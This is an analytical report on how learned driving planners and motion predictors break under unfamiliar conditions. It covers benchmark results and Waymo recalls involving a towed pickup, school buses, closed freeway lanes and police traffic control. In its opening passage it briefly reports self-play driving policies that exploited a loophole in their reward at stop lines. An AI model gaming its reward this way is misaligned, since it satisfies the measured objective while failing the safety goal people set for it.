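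*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) builds on the same ideas, but its policies fell short of GIGAFLOW. They were trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and then tested on two other benchmarks. They disregarded stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. The last fault is understandable, since the policies had trained only with copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) also raises the concern that policies trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

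In a related remedy, Nie and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to cause trouble for an existing learned planner, Plan-R1, and then trained the planner further against them. Plan-R1's score rose from 40.95 to 45.92 on the smaller interPlan set, overtaking the rule-based PDM-Closed. On the full set it rose from 56.64 to 58.74, well short of PDM-Closed's 69.64. Whether learned or rule-based planners score higher on interPlan thus depends on which scenarios are included.

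Their experiments also measured how much this kind of training can worsen ordinary driving. Without the parts of the method that protect it, the score on randomly selected nuPlan scenarios dropped from 90.71 to 88.60, while the score on hard scenarios barely changed.

### Designing a brittleness test

A test of brittleness has to use scenarios the model was not trained on. Fail2Drive forbids training on its routes, scenario definitions and new objects, though it allows general pretraining on other images and text. This rule is hard to enforce once the scenarios are public. Developers can also tune a design by repeatedly checking its score, even if the model never trains on the test. A private set of scenarios would prevent both problems.

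Matched controls show how much of a low score is due to the change, and they can also reveal a loss of skill that an easier test would hide. The planner that Ceresini and colleagues trained on city streets in Parma had a collision rate of 3.75% on familiar scenarios and 2.75% on unfamiliar ones, most notably highways. They attribute the better result mainly to highways having fewer tight turns and complex interactions, but their videos show the car having more trouble staying centred at highway speeds. *Shift & Drift* has no matched pairs either. Its cities differ from nuPlan's in road layout, crowding and driving customs at once, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work.

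Closed-loop simulation is essential for testing whether a planner can recover, but the simulation must stay realistic when the planner leaves the recorded path. A car's sensors miss whatever is hidden behind other vehicles, so if a planner turns into a space the recording car could not see, the simulator may treat it as empty. Canevaro and colleagues avoid this problem by using drone recordings. PLUTO's 26-point jump shows that the behaviour of the simulated traffic matters just as much, so tests should report both reactive and non-reactive results.

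interPlan has only 80 scenarios, which limits what a score can show. Turning one complete failure into a perfect run adds 1.25 points, almost as much as *ExecDiffuser*'s 1.4-point lead over FlowDrive.

Finally, evaluators need to show that each scenario can be solved. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 collisions that Mosaic still caused on Val14 and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. In five, the car started in a collision or immediately before one, and in the other five, the recording contained unstable detections or objects that were not there. When a planner is near the top of the nuPlan rankings, its remaining failures may be due more to the benchmark than to the planner.

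Canevaro and colleagues replayed the human driver's recorded path through each candidate scenario and discarded scenarios where that path caused a collision, left the road or made too little progress. Each remaining scenario therefore has at least one acceptable path if the traffic follows the recording. The check does not guarantee one in reactive traffic, where the recorded path scores only 71.63. interPlan has no recorded solution, because its obstacles were not there when the human drove past.

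Fail2Drive's rule-based driver succeeded on 95.3% of runs on the altered routes, so a few runs have not been shown to be solvable. The driver also knows the position of everything in the simulation, so its success proves that a safe path exists, but not that a car could find it through its cameras in time, for example when a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. A person driving the same route in the simulator with only the model's camera view would be a fairer check.

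## Predicting other road users: new road shapes, a towed truck, school buses

A planner's choices depend on the motion predictor's forecasts of other road users. Researchers have measured how well predictors handle unfamiliar roads and traffic. According to two Waymo recalls, prediction was part of what went wrong on real streets.

### What a predictor outputs and how researchers score it

A motion predictor receives a map of the lanes and each road user's recent track, which usually covers one to five seconds. For each road user of interest, it outputs several possible paths, often six, usually with a probability for each. A path is a list of future positions, for example one every tenth of a second for the next four seconds.

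Researchers compare these paths with what the road user really did. If ŷ(t) is the predicted position at step t and y(t) the true one, then over T steps

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) × Σ |ŷ(t) − y(t)|

final displacement error (FDE) = |ŷ(T) − y(T)|

Suppose a predicted path is 0.5 metres off after one second, 1.5 metres off after two and 4 metres off after three. Its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 4 metres.

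When a predictor outputs six paths, benchmarks usually score only the best one, reporting its average error as minADE and its final error as minFDE. If the best path is off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres at three time steps, the minADE is 0.4 metres, even if the predictor gave that path a probability of only 5%. A planner has to act before the right path is known, so these scores make the predictor look more useful than it is. BrierFDE, a variant of minFDE, adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best path. In this example, the penalty raises the final error from 0.6 to about 1.5.

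Distance errors also don't show direction. A forecast that is a metre too far along the lane may do no harm, but one that is a metre to the side may put a car on the pavement. The off-road rate measures this second kind of error. The hard version is the share of scenes with at least one predicted point outside the drivable area, and the soft version is the average share of predicted points outside it. All these tests are open-loop.

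### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, asked whether predictors' good scores depend on familiar road shapes. They tested LaneGCN, WIMP and DATF, three of the best open-source predictors of the time. All three were trained on Argoverse, a dataset covering 290 km of lanes in Pittsburgh and Miami. They forecast the next three seconds of a car's path from the previous two.

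The researchers turned each recorded scene so that the car faced along the x-axis. They then moved every map point (x, y) to (x, y + f(x − 5)), with distances in metres and f equal to zero for negative values. The road keeps its shape up to five metres ahead of the car and bends after that. The choice of f determines whether it makes a single turn, two turns in opposite directions or a series of ripples. One of the single turns uses f(u) = 0.002u³ for ten metres and continues in a straight line from there. Fifteen metres ahead of the car, that lane has moved two metres sideways and runs at about 31° to its original direction.

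The researchers applied the same transformation to the car's past track and the surrounding vehicles, and slowed the car wherever it was going too fast for the bend. Tyres hold on a curve of radius R up to a speed of √(μgR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, here 0.7. The turn in the example has a tightest radius of about 13 metres, so the limit there is about 34 km/h.

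For each scene and model, a search then looked for the bend that put the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one off-road point.

| Predictor | Original roads | Single turn | Double turn | Ripples | Worst bend of any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
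| Lane-following rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives a worst case, the share of scenes in which at least one bend makes the model fail, so it is a poor guide to how often the model would fail on an ordinary drive in a new city. LaneGCN's soft rate was 23%, so most of its predicted points stayed on the road even in this worst case. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers scored LaneGCN on its most probable path but scored WIMP and DATF, which give no probabilities, on the path closest to the truth.

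The rule-based predictor never left the bent roads, which shows that they are drivable. It steers a simulated car along the centre of the lane, so it could hardly have left the road, and this result does not show that it predicts what people do better than the other models. To check that such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar layouts and found places where LaneGCN's forecasts left the road. They show selected examples and give no failure rate for real streets.

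Bahari and colleagues offer a speculative explanation, which is a form of shortcut learning. In most of the training scenes, the car's past track already shows where it is going, because a car that will turn has usually begun to. A model can therefore score well by extending the track and making little use of the map. On the bent roads, the track gives almost no sign of the turn, and only the map shows it. One of their examples fits this explanation well, as the forecast continues straight where the road curves.

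Retraining helped, but not enough. After ten more passes over a mixture of original and bent scenes, LaneGCN's off-road rate fell from 66% to 46% under the worst bends and from 35% to 21% under moderate ones. The test used the same family of bends as the retraining, so the gains might be smaller on other unfamiliar layouts.

Retraining reduced the share of bent scenes in which the model left the road from two-thirds to under half. Its ADE and FDE on the original roads did not reflect this improvement, staying at 1.35 and 2.98 metres.

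Later predictors have the same weakness. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) tested two newer models on the same bends, averaging over bend types and strengths instead of searching for the worst. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, bending the roads raised the off-road score of Autobots from 0.30 to 1.19 and that of Wayformer from 0.68 to 4.16. An extra training penalty for leaving the road improved Wayformer's scores to 0.28 on the original roads and 1.69 on the bent ones, but the bends still multiplied its score by about six.

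### New datasets and withheld scenes

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) measured how much worse predictors do on a different set of real recordings, rather than on invented bends. They trained three predictors on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, tested them on Argoverse 2, and compared the results with their earlier experiment in the opposite direction. They converted both datasets to a common format, with five seconds of history and 4.1 seconds to predict.

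QCNet, the largest of the three models, had a minADE of 0.344 metres on Waymo data and about double that, 0.695 metres, on Argoverse 2. The smallest model, EP-Q, represents each path as a polynomial, a smooth curve with few adjustable numbers. Its error rose by 70%, from 0.359 to 0.611 metres.

Part of each rise comes from Argoverse 2 being harder. When trained on Argoverse 2 itself, QCNet had an error of 0.400 metres there and EP-Q 0.491. Compared with those baselines, training on Waymo raised QCNet's error by about 74% and EP-Q's by about 24%. The 74% figure may be somewhat too high, because memory limits forced the researchers to give QCNet only the nearest 50 road users and 80 map elements in each Waymo scene.

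The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* traces many failures of this kind to small and narrow datasets. Yao and colleagues found that a larger dataset alone does not prevent them. Their Waymo training set had 472,235 scenes and their Argoverse 2 set had 199,908, but models trained on Waymo mostly transferred worse. The average error of EP-Q's most probable path barely changed when the model was trained on Argoverse 2 and then tested on Waymo, but rose by 78% when it was trained on Waymo and then tested on Argoverse 2.

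Yao and colleagues offer two possible reasons but test neither in a controlled experiment. Waymo's recordings contain less measurement noise, so a model trained on them may handle noisier tracks poorly. The common format may also have made the Waymo task too easy, because it lengthens the history from 1.1 to five seconds, and the difficult manoeuvre may then fall within the history the model is shown.

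Because two datasets differ in many ways at once, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) split a single dataset in several ways in *ControlledShifts*. For each split, they withheld 15% of about 45,000 Waymo scenes for testing. In the control, the withheld scenes were a random sample. In the other three splits, they were scenes with many irrelevant road users, scenes with a high score for safety relevance, or scenes with unusual road layouts. For the split based on irrelevant road users, they also deleted those road users from the test scenes, which should leave a correct forecast unchanged.

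The first four columns of figures show how much minFDE rose on the withheld scenes. The last column shows the rise in the collision rate, which is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path.

| Predictor | Random split | Irrelevant road users deleted | High safety relevance | Unusual layouts | Collision rate, high safety relevance |
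|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past track only | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% | +8.0% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% | +44.7% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% | +20.7% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% | +26.9% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% | +27.5% |

The simple predictor in the first row takes neither the map nor other road users as input, so it serves as a control. Deleting road users cannot affect it, yet its error rose by 12%, so roughly half of the other models' rise probably reflects harder scenes. In the test on unusual layouts, the withheld roads were mostly long, straight corridors, simpler than those in training. The simple predictor did slightly better on them, but all four full models did worse, which suggests that they had learned something about road structure that did not carry over to these roads.

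Distance and safety scores can also move in opposite directions. MTR missed the true path slightly less often in the safety-relevant scenes than in familiar ones (42.0% of cases compared with 43.3%), but its collision rate rose from 5.5% to 7.0%. AutoBot's collision rate had the largest relative increase of the four models but was still the lowest, at 3.2%. Navarro and colleagues conclude that relative degradation can be misleading when used alone. They trained each model only once per split, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

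### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane, with the pickup angled into the traffic lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind in the traffic lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Both contacts happened at low relative speed, and Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports minor damage, no injuries and no riders in either car. The company updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and in February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

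The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), identifies the mistake as an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned sharply to one side, so it never swung into line behind the tow truck. Vehicles nearly always travel the way they point, and trailers nearly always follow the vehicle in front. A predictor that relied on either pattern would have expected the pickup to leave the lane. This explanation is a guess, because the filing leaves the field for the cause blank and does not describe the incorrect prediction. It also does not explain why seeing a truck directly ahead did not make the car brake.

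The second collision shows one way fleet errors differ from human ones. Two cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake, whereas two human drivers who meet the same odd sight minutes apart may well react differently. The first collision did nothing to prepare the second car. Waymo described the situation as exceptionally rare, so the mistake would barely affect a predictor's average error.

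### The school-bus recall

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in several cities slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo attributed this to an interaction between two parts of the software in recall report 25E084, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025.

One part was a set of existing features meant to keep Waymo's cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The other was the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. After that release, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made the car move off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or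 its stop arm out.

Waymo's published design makes it likely that the predictor was learned, but the filing doesn't say so. It also doesn't say that school buses were missing from the training data, what kind of change the company made to the predictor, or what the new method predicted about the buses.

This failure came from a distribution shift inside the software and required no change on the road. The features for priority vehicles began to receive different predictions from those they had worked with before. Ordinary accuracy scores might not have revealed the problem. Suppose a bus stands still for four seconds, but a new predictor forecasts that it will creep forward half a metre. The final error is much smaller than Wayformer's 2.3 metres in the random split, but the forecast might lead a car to treat the bus as trying to leave. Regression tests, which rerun old situations on new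 software, can catch such a fault if they check the whole car's behaviour.

Waymo began using the release widely in mid-September. The first event it later linked to the fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm was back in. Field monitoring detected the pass, and there was no citation. In October, engineers found the cause while examining a rise in such passes. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October, prompted by a media report of a car that drove around a bus in Atlanta.

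On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

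According to the filing, the new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus. This fixes the decision that follows the prediction, which is sensible because the car should then wait even if it wrongly predicts that the bus driver wants to move. The filing mentions other improvements around school buses, but not whether Waymo also corrected the predictor.

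The fault probably does not account for every illegal pass. By the time of the recall, the Austin Independent School District had counted 19 in Austin alone, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), compared with 12 citations in the filing. Atlanta's schools reported six between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any passes before 20 August must have had another cause.

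### Violations after the repair

Cameras on Austin's school buses record drivers who pass them illegally, and the school district kept finding Waymo cars in the footage. Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, but on 20 November the district complained of five violations since then (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Those violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

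Later cases are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* puts the district's total at 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including ones on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), published in late January, gives totals of 23 for Austin and nine for Atlanta. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the video from 19 December, in which a car slows but does not fully stop while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

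In early December, the district had lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Waymo said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" with the district. This suggests its engineers were also looking at how the cars recognise a bus's signals, which involves perception rather than predicting intentions.

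The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, opened its own investigation on 23 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one violation, on 12 January. An empty Waymo car approached a stopped bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to remote assistance, a service whose staff answer cars' questions or suggest paths but do not steer the cars directly. The query was whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

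A person made the immediate error here, which differs from the failure in the recall. The software had stopped the car correctly but did not decide on its own whether the signals were active, and it accepted a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating a violation on 14 January and, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports, one on 25 March.

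In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency also wants to establish what caused these later incidents. The query is not a finding that the update failed.

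Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair, but that alone doesn't show that the cars got worse, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the hotfix, and nearly twelve months then passed before the query. If incidents had split evenly between the two periods, the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 80%, before adjusting for summer holidays or changes in the fleet's mileage. But a complete repair would have left few later incidents. In Austin's figures up to mid-January, most violations came before the repair, so NHTSA's count must include cases after that date, cases in other cities or passes that led to no citation.

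Waymo maintains that the update brought a material improvement and that it has received no citations since March 2026. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. None of the events in question involved a collision.

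The public figures are not enough to show whether Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do. Austin has issued more than 7,000 stop-arm citations, and Waymo's 24 violations would be about 0.3% of that total. That is a worse record than human drivers have if Waymo cars made up less than 0.3% of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and a better one if they made up much more. The recall filing refers to human violation rates without giving them. Waymo also cites a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, but that figure does not measure how often its cars pass stopped buses.

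Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, whereas Waymo kept getting them. A fleet meets far more buses than any one driver, so we should expect some repeat citations even at the same error rate. His comparison is fairer as a criticism of the repair, since a company can correct all its cars at once and Waymo's cars kept making the mistake.

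The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for suspending service when there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars during those hours, which would have kept the service running while engineers worked on the fault.

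## Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's software fix for freeway construction zones failed more clearly than its fix for school buses. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into zones closed for roadworks, and it updated their software. In October and November it recorded 11 more cases of its cars entering closed lanes. California then banned its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo filed a second recall.

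### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first incidents listed in NHTSA's recall report 26E035, as amended on 2 July, happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. In each case, according to the report, the car did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a planned construction zone.

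Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures". The report does not give the extent of this restriction or its end date, but Waymo cars were using Bay Area freeways on 18 May. That day, seven of them drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

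Elliot Slade told CBS News about one such ride, from San Mateo to San Francisco in May. He said the lanes were merging, and he could see construction signs, lights and distant police, when the car sped up. Police chased it through the construction zone, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's account, but it agrees with the recall report, in which Waymo acknowledges that its cars may drive "at speed" in such zones.

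Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. The company told Engadget that it had found "an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving (*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* found no reported injuries or deaths.

### Two causes and the June remedy

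Waymo said its cars entered the closed lanes in Phoenix because they failed to recognise the closure signs. It said the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

A simple calculation shows why the two causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a truck starts to merge towards the car, which can either brake or move into a coned-off lane. Let p be the probability the software gives to that lane being closed, C the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and H the penalty for staying near the truck. The car moves over if

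p × C < H

Suppose the penalty for staying in lane, H, is 10. If the estimated probability that the other lane is closed, p, is 0.9 and the penalty for entering a closed lane, C, is 50, the expected penalty for moving over is 45, so the car stays in its lane. If the software barely recognises the closure and p is only 0.1, the expected penalty drops to 5 and the car enters the closed lane. The car also enters if p is 0.9 but C is only 8, because the expected penalty is then 7.2. An onlooker sees the same manoeuvre in both of these last two cases. Waymo has not published how its planner weighs hazards, and the real method is certainly more complicated.

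Waymo mentions no competing hazard in Phoenix. A car that gains little by taking a ramp should avoid it even if its software detects only a possible closure, so the signs probably had almost no effect on the car's decision to take the ramp.

Waymo only outlined the remedy in the report it submitted to NHTSA on 17 June. The July amendment lists six changes. Waymo does not explain them in detail, so the last two columns of the table are partly inference.

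| Change | How it should help | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Raises p | The signs or cones are arranged in an unfamiliar way |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Raises C relative to H | The software does not recognise the zone |
| Lower speed in a possible construction zone | Limits the harm after an entry | The software does not suspect that it is in one |
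| Better response to emergency vehicles in a possible construction zone | Helps police or road crews stop the car | The same, or the emergency vehicle is elsewhere |
| Better identification of planned construction zones | Keeps the car away from the closure altogether | The closure is unplanned, or the schedule is wrong |
| More use of remote assistance after an entry | Lets a person help the car get out | Help arrives too late |

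Giving construction zones a higher priority helps only if the software recognises them, but advance information about a closure can make up for poor recognition. That information might have prevented all six Phoenix entries, since the closures were planned. Using it is much like deleting a closed street from a navigation service's road graph. The speed reduction shortens braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, so a car at half its original speed needs only a quarter of the distance to brake for a worker.

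Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. According to Waymo's own filing, it "began to resume" freeway driving on 25 June, which is the best date for the start. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* dates the return only to the summer. The filing's wording suggests a gradual return, so some riders may well have waited until July.

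### The recurrence and California's order

Waymo counted eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its recall report for 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That phrase suggests the update was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to help them recognise closures. On 9 November, three cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction and marked with cones.

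| Dates in 2026 | Recorded entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Freeway restrictions and operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway restrictions, then the June remedy |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software update to reduce exposure |
| 9 November | 3 | National freeway pause and a second recall |

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, prohibited Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The order applies to both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV announced the order on 17 November.

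The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were working. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May events (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations to get the order lifted.

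Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips across the United States. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, the three original ones plus Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo kept operating on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week, and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

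On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that this appears to be the entire driverless fleet. The June recall had covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway operation. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that its only interim measure was to keep the cars off freeways.

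Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, in one of the two incidents that the DMV cited. Press reports conflict on the date. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* gives 5 November. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* gives the same date for a construction-zone incident, but mentions only one car. In the passage that Wilkins quotes from the recall report, three cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, but the passage does not name the freeway.

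The number of cars and the timing of the order suggest that the Burlingame incursion happened on 9 November, two days before the order. The DMV's remark about an earlier restriction also fits that date if it refers to the change Waymo made on 6 November, but it could equally refer to the restrictions in May. However, an incursion on 5 November would explain why Waymo made a change the next day, and there may have been two incursions. A federal filing supports only 9 November, so that is the safer date for a three-car entry, though nobody has publicly confirmed that this entry was at Burlingame. The total of 11 is unaffected, because an event on 5 November would already be among the eight.

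### A traffic break and an officer out of sight

In the other incident that the DMV cited, which involved no cones, a Waymo car came up behind California Highway Patrol cars carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes. This holds back the drivers behind and leaves an empty stretch of road ahead where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. The Waymo car tried to pass and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

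Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech* claims that the car perceived the patrol cars only as an obstacle, but it gives no source. The explanation is plausible because overtaking is often the right response to a slow vehicle. A traffic break also lacks most of the cues that identify an ordinary closure. It has no cones or ramp signs, moves along the road, and may not be in any schedule of planned roadworks.

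The June remedy might not have helped here even if it had worked as intended. Waymo said the improved response to emergency vehicles applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and none of the reports places the traffic break in a construction zone.

Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police, which didn't require knowing the manoeuvre's name or purpose. A car could follow a similar rule, such as never overtaking a police vehicle that has its lights on and is moving across several lanes. But a rule that was too broad would make the car stop or crawl whenever a police car was parked on the shoulder.

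On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed recall 26E087, which concerns police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that on 8 May 2026, an officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the intersection looked clear. The car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline, including that the car had followed the officer's directions before losing sight of the officer.

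The car recognized the command at first, so this failure differs from missing a sign. The correct action a few seconds later depended on something that was no longer in view. An intersection with no officer in view looks the same whether an officer has just told the car to wait or was never there, so software that decides only from the current view must treat the two situations alike. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software failed to retain the command or retained it but gave it too little weight.

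The obvious repair is to store the command to stop and cancel it only when the officer signals the car to go or there is good evidence that the officer has stopped directing traffic. A car that waited indefinitely for a signal could block the intersection after the officer had left, so it would also need a way to ask for help. Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September, more than four months after the collision, and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies attributes the later filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The record runs to the end of November, so it covers less than four weeks after the repair was completed.

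### Why the June repair did not hold

The June repair may have been too narrow. The June recall concerned driving at speed in construction zones, whereas the November recall concerns closed freeway lanes in general. Crashes and debris can also close a lane, and software tuned to recognise roadworks might miss those closures. This explanation fits the traffic break but not the entries on 9 November, because those lanes were closed for construction and marked with cones, which the June software was supposed to recognise.

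Another possibility is that Waymo's cars met many more closures in the autumn because the company had added freeway service in Miami in May and in Austin in September. The recalls are a poor measure of how much this exposure grew. The second covers 16% more vehicles than the first, but it also includes sixth-generation cars, and the number of vehicles does not measure how far each one drove on freeways.

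The counts alone show little improvement. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the daily rate fell by about a fifth. The remedy could have halved the risk per freeway mile only if the fleet drove about 60% more freeway miles per day in the autumn. This comparison is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and its filing refers to "other events" without listing them. Also, 12 of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, probably because many cars with the same software met the same closure or similar ones.

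The gap between the two periods is harder to explain by exposure alone. The published counts include no entries for the 14 weeks between 25 June and 30 September, when the spring rate would have produced more than 30. Waymo may have returned to freeways slowly, or it may have counted only from 1 October for the second recall. If the gap is real, the June software may have worked until something else changed.

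One possible new cause is the sixth-generation system. According to the June filing, cars outside that recall could not drive on freeways without a human driver. Wilkins reports that the autumn events involved both generations. Some of the cars that entered closed lanes may therefore have been running a system new to driverless freeway trips, but no published figures divide the events by generation. A later software release could also have weakened the June repair, much as the August 2025 release led to some of the school-bus violations, but nobody has published evidence that the repair was weakened.

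Learned planners in simulation have made a similar mistake, trying to drive around obstacles that blocked the entire road. But Waymo has not said which part of its software failed in either season, so these explanations don't show that a learned model was at fault.

At best, the June remedy made entries into closed lanes less frequent, because cars still drove into a kind of closure it was designed to handle. Exposure to closures can explain why the number of entries stayed high, but not why a car that recognized a closure and prioritized it correctly would enter a coned-off lane. The 6 November update was also inadequate, since three cars entered closed lanes three days later.

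The most useful figure would be the share of encountered closures that the cars wrongly entered. If the fleet encountered 2,000 closures in the spring period and 6,000 in the autumn one, the 13 and 11 entries would be 0.65% and 0.18% of encounters, a reduction of more than 70%. If it encountered 2,000 in each period, the reduction would be only 15%. Waymo should be able to estimate the number of encounters from its driving logs and official closure records, but it would also have to count closures that its cars failed to recognise, because leaving them out would omit the worst failures.

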